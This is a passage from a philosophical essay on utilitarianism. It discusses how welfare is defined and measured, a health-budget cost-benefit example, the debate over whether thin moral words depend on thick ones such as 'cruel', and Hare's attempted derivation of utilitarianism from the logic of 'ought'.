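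Utilitarians must also decide how foresight bears on whether an act is right, and the facts alone do not settle this. Anscombe complained that people who judge acts by their expected consequences can excuse the most disgraceful conduct if they can make a case that they did not foresee the results. Some utilitarians avoid this by judging acts by what actually happens, but then a careful surgeon acts wrongly whenever a patient dies of something nobody could have detected. Others judge acts by what it was reasonable to expect, which at least rules out carelessness as an excuse.

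### Welfare

Anscombe thought that Bentham and Mill took pleasure for granted, and she considered this "a fatal objection from the very outset" to their theory. Since John Locke, she wrote, philosophers had treated pleasure as an internal impression, something like a sensation. She argued that if that is right, it is superficial to make pleasure the point of what people do. Aristotle had seen the difficulty. He wanted pleasure to be both the same as the activity a person enjoys and different from it, and in her opinion this reduced him to babbling about the bloom on the cheek of youth.

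Her argument is very brief, so an example may help. A man spends his Sundays growing roses and enjoys it. If his pleasure were just a sensation that gardening happened to cause, he should not mind getting the same sensation from a pill instead. Most gardeners would mind. The man's pleasure is in growing roses, and nobody can describe it properly without mentioning them.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to measure pleasure by the strength of a sensation, but it may not refute utilitarianism. A hedonist, who holds that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, can say that pleasure is a favourable attitude to what one is doing or feeling. Other utilitarians measure welfare by satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, although Anscombe thought philosophers had failed to understand "wanting" too. She wanted them to investigate these concepts within the philosophy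 of psychology and to set ethics aside while they did so. So she did not regard the difficulty about pleasure as a moral one, and people could presumably solve it without making moral judgments.

Phillips and Mounce, who like Beardsmore took their approach to ethics from Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a moral difficulty for Foot's view. Hamilton (2004) reports in *Dying to the Self* that Foot argued everyone has reason to avoid injury, because anyone who wants anything has reason to want the use of his limbs. She hoped to use such facts to support conclusions about how people should behave. In *On Morality's having a Point*, Phillips and Mounce disputed the related idea that people need virtues such as honesty to flourish, just as plants need water.

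Their best-known example is an argument about birth control between a scientific rationalist and a Roman Catholic housewife. The rationalist points out that having many children endangers a mother's health and will leave the family short of money. The housewife speaks of the honour of bringing children into the world and of obedience to God. The rationalist thinks she would harm herself by having another child, while she thinks she would harm herself by refusing one. They cannot settle the question by finding out which course does more harm, because they also disagree about what harm is.

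The argument is roughly that people can use facts about harm to settle a moral dispute only if they agree about what counts as harm. What they count as harm depends partly on what they think matters in life, and people with different moral outlooks disagree about that. So facts about harm cannot settle disputes between them. Hamilton reports that Phillips and Mounce extended the point to other cultures in their later book *Moral Practices*. If members of a society wound a prisoner so that he can show his courage, an outsider who calls this torture may have misunderstood what they are doing.

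Beardsmore made a similar objection to Mill. Mill proposed to rank two kinds of pleasure by asking competent judges, people who had experienced both. According to Hamilton, Beardsmore replied that the judges will agree only if they already share the same values, whereas Mill hoped for agreement between people whose values differ.

The birth control case supports a weaker conclusion than Phillips and Mounce drew from it. The housewife can agree with the rationalist that labour hurts, that a seventh child will be expensive and that her doctor is worried, but she disagrees about whether all this makes her life worse on the whole. Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, had already asked how anyone could know, without examining each argument in detail, that both sides always have an impregnable position. One case of deadlock does not show that every moral argument may end the same way. Onora O'Neill,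 another critic whom Hamilton discusses, thought that philosophers of this school exaggerated how completely communication breaks down between people of different traditions.

Even a few deadlocks are a problem for a utilitarian, however, because she needs a welfare figure for everyone. If the rationalist puts the effect of the seventh child on the mother's welfare at minus 5 and the mother puts it at plus 5, the total depends on whose figure the utilitarian uses. If she measures welfare by preferences, she will use the mother's. But that is a controversial view of welfare, and the mother herself may reject it. If the mother thinks obeying God is good for people whether or not they want to, she will not think their welfare depends on what they prefer.

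Scientists who study well-being face the same choice. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), calls many of their hypotheses "mixed claims", meaning empirical claims about causes or statistical relations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. To test it, a researcher might ask commuters how satisfied they are with their lives or how they feel on the train, or look at their health and friendships. People who travel two hours a day to a job they love might count as contented on the first measure and miserable on the second. More data will not settle which measure captures how well their lives are going.

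Alexandrova does not think this makes the science worthless. She wants researchers to state their value judgments openly, find out whether they are controversial, and consult the people the research will affect. That is sensible advice for a utilitarian too, although consultation may produce a definition of welfare that people can accept for some purpose without showing that it is correct. Also, a judgment about what is good for someone need not be a moral judgment. I can think that smoking is bad for my uncle without thinking that he, or anyone else, has done wrong.

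A hedonist can answer Phillips and Mounce more directly by saying that pain is bad under any outlook. The housewife and the rationalist both dislike toothache. Whittaker, following Wittgenstein, gives this some support. People who see that someone is hurt reach out to soothe the place that hurts, and they pick up crying babies without asking whether they should. Whittaker thinks that children learn the word "pain" against a background of such reactions, and that moral teaching about kindness also relies on them. He admits that some people don't seem to react this way.

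People whose outlooks seem to make suffering a good thing find a use for pain, and that use depends on pain being unpleasant. Whittaker mentions the Dalai Lama, who is grateful to the Chinese, although they forced him to flee Tibet, because he treats the harm as an opportunity for spiritual enlightenment. He still realises that Tibetans have been harmed, which is why his gratitude is remarkable. Similarly, a religious penitent who wears a hair shirt doesn't believe that itching is pleasant, since wearing the shirt would be no penance if it didn't hurt.

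I think the hedonist is right about this, so not every judgment about welfare varies with moral outlook. But he needs to show that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes, and the badness of toothache does not show that. The housewife can agree that every contraction is bad and still think that the honour of motherhood makes her life better. If the hedonist replies that honour improves a life only when somebody enjoys it, he is defending his own view of what matters rather than relying on a judgment everyone shares.

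### Whose welfare, and how much it counts

Smart was undecided about whether benevolence should extend to all mankind or to all sentient beings. A hedonist has a good reason to include animals, since he thinks pain is bad and many animals feel it. Leaving them out would be arbitrary but not inconsistent. One can agree that a calf is in pain and that this is bad for the calf, yet deny that it makes any difference to what people should do. Either view of whether it makes a difference is a moral judgment. Whether fish feel pain is a question for biologists, though their answer matters only if the pain of animals counts.

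A different question is how to count people who do not exist yet. A government might have to choose between planning a town of 100 people with 5 units of welfare each and a town of 300 people with 2 units each. The totals are 500 and 600, so the principle of utility favours the larger and less happy town. A utilitarian who cares about average welfare will prefer the smaller one. Others will say that nobody is worse off for never having existed, so the extra 200 people should not enter the sum unless they are going to exist anyway. They would still disagree if everyone knew exactly how happy both towns would be.

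Once the utilitarian knows whose welfare to include, she counts everyone equally. Maclean (1993), in *The Elimination of Morality*, describes a fire in which a man can rescue either a leading cancer researcher or the researcher's cleaner, who is the man's mother. Some people would say he should save the researcher, whose work will help the sick. Others would say he should save the woman who brought him up. Maclean adds a third answer, that it makes no moral difference whom he saves, because both are human beings whose lives have equal worth.

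Someone who says it makes no difference is counting lives equally. A utilitarian counts units of welfare equally, as in Broome's sum, so she will favour the researcher if the researcher's survival brings more units to more people. Counting units equally also requires comparing one person's units with another's, which is a separate difficulty.

Maclean believes that all three answers have a rational justification and that philosophy alone cannot determine which is correct. A utilitarian will disagree, and may be able to argue for her answer. She can also allow for the son's feelings to some extent, since children's devotion to their mothers probably increases welfare. But she cannot treat "she is my mother" as a reason that matters in itself, and she needs a moral argument to persuade a son to stop treating it as one.

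### A health budget

Governments use a method related to the utilitarian sum when they decide whether to permit a chemical or build a dam. According to *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), officials identify the risks, costs and benefits of a policy, convert them into dollars, and add them to see whether the benefits are greater. If the proposal is to coat vegetables with a carcinogenic wax so that they keep longer, officials have to put a dollar figure on the workers' risk of cancer as well as on the cost of labour.

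In a 1977 essay on utilitarianism and cost-benefit analysis, MacIntyre argued that nobody can begin such an analysis without making judgments that it does not provide. Officials consider only a few of the possible alternatives, so somebody must first choose which ones. They must also decide what counts as a consequence of a policy, how far into the future to look, whose costs and benefits matter, and how to compare things as unlike as slightly cheaper electricity and the permanent loss of a beautiful landscape.

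An invented example shows how much can depend on these decisions. A health board has enough money for one of two programmes. Home visits would give 100 people 2 units of welfare each, a total of 200. Surgery would give 10 people 15 units each, a total of 150. The board is about to choose home visits when a surgeon points out that her patients will gain 15 units every year, whereas the visits help only once. Over five years the totals are 200 for the visits and 750 for surgery.

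Then a nurse reminds the board that many of the people who would receive visits live with relatives exhausted from caring for them. The visits would help 200 relatives by 3 units each, which adds 600. The visits now total 800 units, compared with 750 for surgery. If the board looks one year further ahead, surgery has the higher total again.

| Years counted | People counted | Home visits | Surgery |
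|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients | 200 | 150 |
| 5 | Patients | 200 | 750 |
| 5 | Patients and relatives | 800 | 750 |
| 6 | Patients and relatives | 800 | 900 |

The order changes three times, although the estimates of what each programme does for anyone in a year stay the same. It could also change in other ways. A board member might think that a health service exists mainly for patients and propose counting relatives at half weight, which would reduce the five-year total for the visits to 500. Or somebody might point out that many of these people are ill because their houses are damp, and that mending the roofs would produce 1,000 units for the same money.

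According to the principle of utility, the board should count every year in which anyone benefits and give everyone, relatives included, full weight. It should choose the roofs if they would do the most good. By that standard, the table's one-year total is a mistake. MacIntyre's argument therefore does much less damage to the principle as an account of what makes an act right than to the board's method of deciding. James DeLong makes a related point in the Cato Institute's *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, arguing that officials can use cost-benefit analysis for practical reasons, whatever their values, without being utilitarians. If that is true, some faults in the method are not faults in utilitarianism.

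But the board has to meet on Thursday and cannot trace every effect. It might use the principle to decide when to stop, comparing the time and money further inquiry would take with the good it would do, but for that it would need to know roughly what it was going to find. In practice it will probably follow custom, which in a health service usually means counting patients. Anscombe similarly said that philosophers who judge by consequences invariably take their standard for what is a borderline case from their own society or circle.

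This matters especially to anyone who recommends utilitarianism mainly as a way of making decisions. Wolff offers a highly qualified defence of utilitarianism and cost-benefit analysis as decision procedures rather than moral theories. He compares them to a powerful but destructive technology that people may use if they understand the conditions of safe use and can reliably meet them. Someone who defends the method this way cannot answer MacIntyre by describing an ideal total that includes every effect on everyone. The conditions of safe use would have to include guidance about relatives and years.

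### Moral, practical and factual presuppositions

Some of what the board needs to know is plainly factual, such as how long the benefits of surgery last and how many relatives there are. The hospital likewise needs to know whether its doctor will fall asleep. These facts may be hard to establish, but anyone whose theory gives any weight to consequences would need them, including Ross.

Other presuppositions are practical. The board has to decide how many alternatives to draw up and how long to trace their effects. A person who makes these decisions badly may waste time or overlook something important, but she is not rejecting the principle of utility, since a utilitarian would criticise her by that same principle. Still, practical decisions can conceal moral ones. If a board leaves out relatives every year because they are difficult to count, after a while it is treating them as if they did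 not matter.

The moral presuppositions concern whose welfare counts, whether it all counts equally, whether foreseen harms matter as much as intended ones, and whether any act is too dreadful to consider. The dispute about the doctor's night shift probably belongs here too. Welfare does not fit neatly into any of the three groups. Psychologists can measure satisfaction, and philosophers may be able to explain what pleasure is without moral judgments, but deciding what makes a life go well still requires a value judgment, which in cases like the housewife's is hard to separate from a moral outlook.

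A utilitarian can say that most of these moral judgments are part of her principle, not hidden additions to it. To accept the principle is to accept that everyone's welfare counts equally and that only outcomes matter. This is a fair answer to the charge of concealment, since any moral principle has moral content. But she still has to defend those judgments, and she cannot do so by adding up welfare. For example, the board cannot use the figure of 800 to show that relatives should count, because it had already included them when it calculated that figure.

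## Whether general moral words depend on specific ones

The principle of utility contains one plainly moral word, the general, or "thin", word "right". Someone who calls an act right or wrong can usually add a more specific, or "thick", word, such as "kind", "honest" or "fair" for a right act and "cruel", "rude" or "disloyal" for a wrong one. Utilitarians hope to explain what is wrong with cruelty, so it matters to them whether thin words depend on thick ones. If "wrong" only summarizes words like "cruel", they may have the order of explanation backwards.

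Susan Hurley named the main positions in *Natural Reasons* (1989). Centralism is the view that thin concepts, such as "right" and "good", are central and that thick concepts derive from them, and non-centralism is the denial of that view. In *Thick Evaluation* (2017), Kirchin distinguishes two ways to deny centralism. Some think that thick concepts come first and that thin ones are abstractions from them. Others, including Kirchin, think that neither kind comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "non-centralism" more narrowly than Hurley did, for the view that thick and thin concepts do not depend on each other in any interesting way.

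In this debate, one concept comes before another if people need the first to construct the second, as they need the concept of a horse to have the concept of a stable. This is not about which word a child learns first. The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse remarks that even toddlers can know what "Be kind to your brother" requires, and few toddlers could say what makes an act right. A centralist can accept this, just as Frege accepted that people may need experience to learn mathematics.

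Hurley compared moral concepts with concepts of colour. Nobody understands "coloured" without understanding "red", "blue" or some other colour word. Kirchin thinks that explaining "coloured" as "filled in visually" is probably just another way of saying "coloured". Nor can anyone define "red" as "coloured" plus some other feature, since the only feature that would work is redness. So in at least one family of concepts, the specific ones are not made out of the general one. Moral concepts may be different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nothing can be red and yellow all over, but an act can be both selfish and brutal. A red thing is also always coloured, whereas a rude act is not always bad, because some situations call for rudeness.

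### A description with a verdict added

Hare was a centralist. He held that a thick word both describes and commends, and that people can separate the two. Someone who calls a clerk industrious describes him as working hard and steadily and also commends him for it, which Hare regarded as a kind of prescribing. If she later decides that the clerk is wasting his life, she can keep the description and withdraw the commendation by saying only that he works hard and steadily, since the facts about his day don't require her to praise him.

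A centralist need not share Hare's view of prescriptions. Hurka's *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing* describes a group of British philosophers, active from the 1870s to the 1950s, who mostly believed in objective moral truths and tried to state them all with one or two basic concepts. Sidgwick used "ought", and Moore, in his early work, used "good". Ross, in *The Right and the Good*, needed both "right" and "good". They thought they could define words like "courageous" and "generous" by combining their basic concepts with some description.

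Hurka thinks that this economy made them better at explaining things. The Spartans who fought at Thermopylae were courageous, but a man who risks his life to keep a robber from taking a penny is foolhardy. If courage means, roughly, accepting harm for a sufficiently great good, the difference is easy to explain, because Sparta's cause was worth dying for and a penny is not. Someone who thinks that people simply perceive courage in some acts and foolhardiness in others has no such explanation. A non-centralist can reply that he too can point to the cause and the penny, and that he denies only that such facts amount to a definition of courage.

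In another argument, Hurka considers a parent who wonders whether a child would have a better life with more virtue and less pleasure, or the reverse. Hurka thinks the question can arise only if virtue and pleasure have the same kind of value, so that the parent can ask which life has more of it. This argument is less persuasive because it assumes that the values a rational person weighs must reduce to one, which Sen and Williams doubted. The parent may have to choose without a common measure of virtue and pleasure.

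### Rudeness and murder

Foot attacked Hare's account with the word "rude". People use it to express mild condemnation, but they cannot apply it to anything they like. She suggested that behaviour is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. This may be a matter of convention, as when a man keeps his hat on in another person's house, or it may be natural, as when he pushes someone out of the way. She then imagined a man who calls it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, although he does not believe this offends anybody. He might scold children for it, but he could not apologise for doing it himself, since he would have to admit that he had offended no one. She concluded that he does not really think slow walking is rude and is only using the word, much as someone sitting on a chair might use the words "pile of hay".

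If she is right, a person contradicts himself if he admits that a remark caused this kind of offence but denies that it was rude, so a condemnation would follow from a fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply modelled on one of Hare's. Suppose that overt sexual display is lewd by definition, and that whatever is lewd is bad in some way. Then anyone who admits that a dance is an overt sexual display has to agree that it is bad in some way. But many people would admit that the dance is an overt sexual display and deny that it is bad in any way, without contradicting themselves. Hare's own version used ethnic insults. By the same reasoning, anyone who admitted a fact about someone's origins would have to despise him.

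Foot partly anticipated this reply. She granted that a man might reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people as polite or rude, and said that arguments with him about rudeness "would not so much break down as never begin". Someone who refuses on principle to call anything lewd is in the same position. So her example shows that people who use a thick word cannot each choose what counts as evidence for it, but not that the facts oblige anyone to use the word.

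In *Moral Notions*, first published in 1967, Kovesi (2004) asked how people come to have such words. He began with tables. People can see that a thing is yellow, but they do not see a separate quality of being a table, nor do they build the concept out of hardness, smoothness and colour. They have tables because they find it convenient to sit with their knees bent and need a flat surface at the right height for cups and writing. Kovesi called this reason the form of the concept. He used "matter" for everything that can vary from one table to another, such as the wood or iron, the number of legs and even the shape.

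Murder has form and matter too. A murderer may use a knife or poison, or push someone off a cliff, and nobody could complete the list. According to Kovesi, all these acts are murder because someone intentionally takes an innocent person's life for personal gain or satisfaction. A jury that had only the list would not know how to classify a killing done by interfering with a pacemaker, but a jury that understood why the other acts were on the list would. In her foreword to the book, Foot traces such concepts to activities like finding fault and deciding how to behave. On this account, people sorted killings as they did because they already wanted to prevent and condemn some of them, rather than sorting them neutrally first and disapproving of some later.

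This is a good objection to the idea that the descriptive half of a thick concept is there in the world for anyone to notice, but not yet to centralism. "Table" also has a form, and calling something a table doesn't praise it, so a concept can serve a human need without being evaluative. A centralist could also say that people wanted to prevent these killings because they thought them wrong, which would mean they already had a thin concept.

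### Whether an outsider could predict "cruel"

McDowell's argument about the outsider who cannot follow "chaste" is also the best-known argument against centralism. He stated it for virtues in general, but it applies to "cruel" as well. If "cruel" were a neutral description with a verdict added, an outsider could learn the description and predict which new acts people would call cruel, without trying to understand why they mind those acts. No outsider could do that, so "cruel" is not a neutral description with a verdict added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the point with Margaret Little's examples of cruelty: kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, and giving a party and forgetting to invite somebody. A spinal tap, in which a doctor puts a needle into a patient's back, also hurts but is not cruel. Nora, with her meter for pleasure and pain, would group the doctor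 with the person who kicks the dog and would probably overlook the forgotten invitation.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that an outsider would fail but deny that this refutes centralism. They think McDowell considered only the simplest kind of analysis, in which the description settles by itself what the word applies to. "Kraut" works like that, since it applies to all Germans and adds contempt. The descriptions in other words may be incomplete, and people complete them by deciding what is good or bad. Suppose one person thinks a just distribution of happiness is equal, and another thinks it matches merit. On this analysis, both use "just" to mean that a distribution is good because of how it distributes things. An outsider who did not know which distributions they thought good could not predict what either of them would call just.

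The gap in "cruel" is in a different place. Hilary Putnam objected that cruelty cannot just mean causing deep suffering. Surgeons caused great suffering before they had anaesthetics, but they were not normally cruel. And someone who debauches a young person to keep her from fulfilling a great talent may be very cruel even if she never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that a cruel act is, roughly, a bad act in which someone causes an evil either because he wants it or because he is indifferent to it. The surgeons did not want the pain, and the loss of a great talent is an evil. People have to know what is an evil before they can apply the word "cruel", which is why Nora fails. But "an evil" here means only "something bad", so they need not already know what "cruel" means.

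The analysis fits Little's examples fairly well. It does less well with a surgeon who operates skilfully but is bored by his patients' pain. His operations may count as cruel under the definition, although most people would call him callous instead. A philosopher could add a clause to exclude him, and Elstein and Hurka offer their analyses only as sketches. But if she keeps adding clauses until the definition matches her sense of what is cruel, she may be relying on the concept she set out to define.

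The evils themselves raise another difficulty. Elstein and Hurka allow that thick judgments can be evidence for thin ones, but think that the thin ones come first in explanation, whichever people discover first. The fact that Greece was worth preserving explains why the Spartans were courageous, not the other way round. This is convincing about Greece but less so about the party. The woman whom nobody invited missed little by not being there, and the slight is what hurts her. If someone asks what was so bad about it, the natural answer uses another thick word, such as "humiliating". A centralist will try to analyse that word too, and a hedonist will say that humiliation is bad only because it feels bad. Both would have to show that the analysis eventually ends in thin words.

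### Seeing and choosing

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought Hare had misdescribed moral disagreement. Bergqvist (2018) explains in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism* that Hare believed people can adopt a set of concepts without adopting a moral view, so two people could describe the world in the same terms and choose different principles. Murdoch replied in "Vision and Choice in Morality" (1956) that people who disagree may have different visions of the situation they are in. One of them may be unable to see how the other applies a word to new cases, or why anybody would want to. The rationalist and the housewife who argued about birth control are in something like this position.

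Murdoch's later book *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) describes a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him and finds his wife noisy, undignified and tiresomely juvenile. She behaves beautifully to the girl, but she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, so she looks again and gradually comes to find her daughter-in-law gay, spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch thinks the woman has achieved something morally, even though her outward conduct has not changed. A centralist might say that she has kept her description and reversed her verdict, which is plausible for the noise. But then he has to explain why she needed to look at the girl again, since nobody needs to do that to reverse a verdict on facts they already have.

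In "Against Dryness" (1961), Murdoch complained of a general loss of concepts. She thought people had lost much of their moral and political vocabulary, and with it a detailed picture of the virtues. This claim is hard to test, and English has kept "smug" and "petty" and has since gained "sexist". But her complaint suggests a danger in taking centralism as practical advice. People who used only "right" and "wrong" could still condemn petty acts, but they would be less likely to notice them.

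Williams called thick concepts such as "coward" both world-guided and action-guiding, whereas thin concepts are supposed only to guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who believe in objective moral truths will presumably disagree about thin concepts, since they think the world also determines what is right. Williams also imagined a uniform and unreflective society whose members have only thick concepts. He thought that judgments about what is good or bad come from reflection, so these people could know that a man was treacherous without ever thinking he was bad.

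If such a society is possible, people can have thick concepts without thin ones, and centralism is false. But its members may have the thin concepts and lack only the words for them. They presumably praise brave people and avoid treacherous ones. Kirchin thinks that people express bare approval all the time by saying things like "fine" or "uh-huh", and Williams's traditional people may do something similar.

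### Understanding a word and rejecting its verdict

Most of these arguments assume that a verdict is part of a thick word's meaning. Pekka Väyrynen doubts this. According to Kirchin, he thinks that people who use such words typically convey approval or disapproval through context, tone of voice and the like, and that the words themselves do not mean that anything is good or bad.

"Chaste" seems to support him. A person can say that Isolde is chaste and add that this may or may not be a good thing, or report that Pam thinks a show is lewd without implying anything against sexual display. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least some English speakers find the remark about Isolde acceptable, whereas an ethnic insult conveys contempt even when the speaker says he is using it neutrally.

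Väyrynen also answers McDowell. The word "pain" is arguably not evaluative, yet perhaps nobody can say what all pains have in common, in every creature that feels them, without using the concept of pain. The same may be true of "cruel". An outsider's failure to predict how the word is used would then show only that it has no exact equivalent in other terms, which Kovesi's example of tables suggests is common. Väyrynen also appeals to simplicity. If general principles of conversation can explain how listeners pick up a speaker's disapproval, philosophers need not put the disapproval into the meaning of each thick word.

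Kirchin disagrees. He thinks a concept can be evaluative even if people sometimes use it without approving or disapproving of anything. The danger of a cliff is usually a reason to keep away from it but sometimes a reason to go there, and "dangerous" expresses the same concept both times. Simon Blackburn similarly objected to the view that "lewd" expresses a special feeling of censure, since people sometimes rejoice in lewdness. On Kirchin's view, a neutral remark about Isolde proves very little. He admits that he has no conclusive argument, and the dispute depends partly on what philosophers choose to call evaluative.

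"Cruel" is a harder case. "He was cruel to his sister, which may or may not be a bad thing" sounds very odd. This may be because of what the word means, or because almost everybody disapproves of cruelty and so has little use for a neutral way of mentioning it. A bully who is proud of his cruelty provides a better test. He understands the word, and may be quicker than most people to see which remark will hurt, but he rejects the verdict that he should not make it. Still, he has to know that what he does is bad for his victim, because he wants it to be. In terms of Elstein and Hurka's analysis, he rejects the evaluation of the act but must keep the evaluation of what the victim suffers.

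People can therefore understand either word and reject the moral judgment it expresses, as Hare thought. But he was wrong to think that "cruel" without the condemnation is a neutral description. It still includes the idea of something being bad for someone, though that idea is very close to the idea of welfare.

### Stating and explaining with thin words

A hedonist can state the principle of utility with one thin word, "right", and one psychological word, "pleasure". A utilitarian who speaks of welfare instead may also be able to avoid thick words. Hurka points out that Sidgwick had no separate basic concept of welfare and defined a person's own good as what he ought to desire if he considered only his own existence.

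Centralism would suit utilitarianism very well. Hare, who later tried to derive utilitarianism from the logic of moral words, was a centralist, and Elstein and Hurka's analyses suggest how a utilitarian could explain thick concepts. If pleasure is the only good, a courageous act is, roughly, one in which a person accepts harm in order to produce more pleasure than the harm will take away. Elstein and Hurka give the example of a woman who sacrifices her career to make a symbolic protest that leads to no further benefits. People who think symbolic acts have value in themselves may call her courageous, but a hedonist would have to call her foolhardy, because the protest produces too little pleasure to outweigh the harm.

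Suppose instead that non-centralism is true, and people understand "wrong" only because they understand words like "cruel", "unfair" and "dishonest". Utilitarianism would still make sense to them. They could ask whether all wrong acts have something in common, and a utilitarian could suggest that each produced less welfare than some alternative would have. Similarly, people who need "red" and "blue" to understand "coloured" can understand a physicist who says that an object's colour depends on the light it reflects. Only somebody like Nora, who has none of the specific concepts, would not understand the utilitarian's suggestion.

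Non-centralism may even help with a difficulty in Bentham, who wrote that "right", "wrong" and "ought" have meaning only in conjunction with the principle of utility. Foot thought Bentham's critics had not proved him wrong, so he might be correct. But if "right" just means "productive of the most pleasure", then "it is right to produce the most pleasure" means only that producing the most pleasure produces the most pleasure. Hurka reports that Sidgwick saw the same problem in equating "good" with "pleasant", and concluded that readers should interpret Bentham more charitably. To make a claim that people could dispute, a utilitarian needs "right" to have a meaning already, and that meaning could have come from the thick concepts.

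She has more trouble explaining why particular acts are wrong. Suppose Anna's colleagues deliberately leave her out of a party, and somebody asks what was wrong with that. The ordinary answer is that it was cruel. If "wrong" sums up considerations like cruelty, this answer seems complete, and an appeal to total welfare looks like a competing explanation. Hursthouse's virtue ethics develops this kind of view into a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hursthouse holds that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances, and she gives guidance in thick terms, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is cruel".

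A utilitarian can answer that conceptual order need not match the order of explanation. People had the concept of heat before anyone explained heat by the motion of molecules, and they needed the concept to understand the explanation. Similarly, "wrong" may come from "cruel" even if cruel acts are wrong because they reduce welfare. This answer is fair, but it leaves her with more work. If centralism were true, she could hope to define each thick concept with thin words and some description, and then apply her theory to the thin words. Without such definitions, she has to show separately for cruelty, disloyalty and every other thick concept that welfare accounts for the importance people attach to it.

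A utilitarian can account for much cruelty by the suffering of its victims, but cruel motives are harder to account for. Two nurses might give the same painful and necessary injection, one sorry about the pain and the other enjoying it, without their patients ever knowing the difference. Only the nurse who enjoys it is cruel, but total wellbeing differs only by her enjoyment, which counts in favour of what she did. The utilitarian will say that both injections were right, and that enjoying patients' pain is a fault because it is likely to lead the nurse to do harm on other days.

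She can treat disloyalty in the same way. If a man secretly breaks a promise to his dead father and nobody is worse off, she can call him disloyal and consider disloyalty a dangerous trait, while denying that he acted wrongly. This explains why people find the word "disloyal" useful. But many of them think he wronged his father, and she still has to persuade them that he did not.

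## Attempts to justify utilitarianism without moral premises

If a utilitarian could derive her principle from premises that everyone must accept, whatever they think of loyalty and cruelty, she would not have to persuade people case by case about disloyal sons and cruel nurses. Hare tried to derive it from the logic of the word "ought", and the economist John Harsanyi from the theory of rational choice. Sidgwick relied on axioms that he thought self-evident, and Roger Crisp has proposed doing ethical theory without moral concepts. If one of these attempts succeeded, the isolation objection would fail as a claim about justification, because a general principle would have been justified without relying on the moral beliefs that surround it. Nora, who has no concept of a person, might still not understand that principle.

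### Hare's derivation from "ought"

In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Hare wrote that he relied entirely on the formal properties of moral concepts. He held that a moral judgment prescribes for everyone in similar circumstances, no matter who occupies which position, and that anyone who sincerely accepts it wants people to act on it. He gave the full argument in his book *Moral Thinking*.

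Suppose Ruth wants to burn some garden rubbish, and her neighbour Sam, who has weak lungs, wants her not to. Her preference has a strength of 4 and his has a strength of 7. Ruth asks whether she ought to light the fire. Hare's argument goes roughly like this.

1. If Ruth judges that she ought to light it, she prescribes lighting it.
2. She prescribes the same for every case just like this one, including a case in which she has Sam's position, his lungs and his preferences.
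3. To judge rationally, she must know the facts, and these include how strongly she would object in Sam's position.
4. She cannot know this unless she now objects, with the same strength of 7, to the fire in the case where she is in that position.
5. So she now has a preference of 4 for the fire and a preference of 7 against it, and the only prescription she can accept for all the positions together is the one with the stronger total behind it.

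By Hare's method, Ruth ought not to light the fire, because the preferences total 4 for it and 7 against. If two children next door would also enjoy the fire, each with a preference of strength 2, the total in favor rises to 8 and she ought to light it. The method therefore leads to a utilitarianism that measures welfare by preferences. Hare thought Ruth would reach it without relying on any moral conviction.

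Ruth can escape Hare's derivation at the start by never asking what she ought to do. Hare admitted that the logic of moral words does not bind people who refuse to use them, and added a separate argument that it is prudent to be moral. Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, lays out the derivation in eleven steps and puts this claim about prudence first. He points out that a purely selfish person would most prefer a world where everyone else is moral and he is not. Laws and disapproval make such a life harder, but a law that punishes Ruth for stealing Sam's spade does not punish her for hurting his feelings. At most, then, the derivation binds people who already use the moral "ought", which is itself a background concept, though a thin one.

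Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, thought its premises did not support so strong a conclusion. If Hare is right, people can disagree about morality only because one of them has a fact wrong or has made a logical mistake. Nagel imagined a libertarian who believes that nobody should tax him to support poor single mothers, and that if he were a poor single mother, it would be wrong to tax other people to feed him. The libertarian is prescribing universally, as is a socialist who wants the state to tax the rich whoever they are, and neither is misusing the word "ought".

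Hare could answer that the libertarian has not really imagined being poor, but that answer requires a stronger kind of universality than the meaning of moral words provides. Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, cites J. L. Mackie's distinction between several degrees of universality. At the lowest degree, people must not treat two cases differently merely because different individuals are involved, so Ruth cannot say that she may light fires simply because she is Ruth. At the highest, she must set aside all her tastes and ideals and take on those of each person in turn. Mackie thought that the meaning of moral language included at most the lowest degree.

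The fourth step, about knowledge, seems to be false even when only one person is involved. Williams knows that if his house caught fire, he would want to get his family out more than almost anything, and he takes precautions because he knows this. But his present wish for an escape route is much weaker than the wish he would have during a fire, and it would be irrational for it to be as strong, because a fire is unlikely.

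The step from knowing to preferring also fails when two people are involved. A cruel person, unlike a merely brutal one, often understands exactly how his victim feels, yet he has no wish to help. Hare called the connection between knowing and preferring a conceptual truth "in the sense of 'know' that moral thinking demands". Williams replied that moral thinking demands no special sense of the word. If Hare counts someone as knowing how Sam feels only if she wants what Sam wants, he has included sympathy in his definition of knowledge.

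Hare also corrects the preferences that Ruth takes on. If Sam objects to the smoke because he falsely believes it contains arsenic, Ruth in Sam's position would share that belief, but Hare tells her to count what Sam would want if he had the facts right and thought clearly. This may be good advice, but it does not come from imagining that she is Sam. Williams thought that utilitarian benevolence here appeals to sympathy for its justification and ends in paternalism.

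Nagel found two further gaps in the last step, which remain even if Ruth does acquire all these preferences. First, she can combine what she would want in each position into a preference covering all of them in more than one way. She might give extra weight to the worst position, for instance, and Nagel doubted that maximising expected satisfaction is always right even for one person choosing for herself. Second, what she wants to happen universally does not settle what she will prescribe universally. She could instead ask what anyone in her position would have reason to do, and answer that people may favour their own concerns to some extent.

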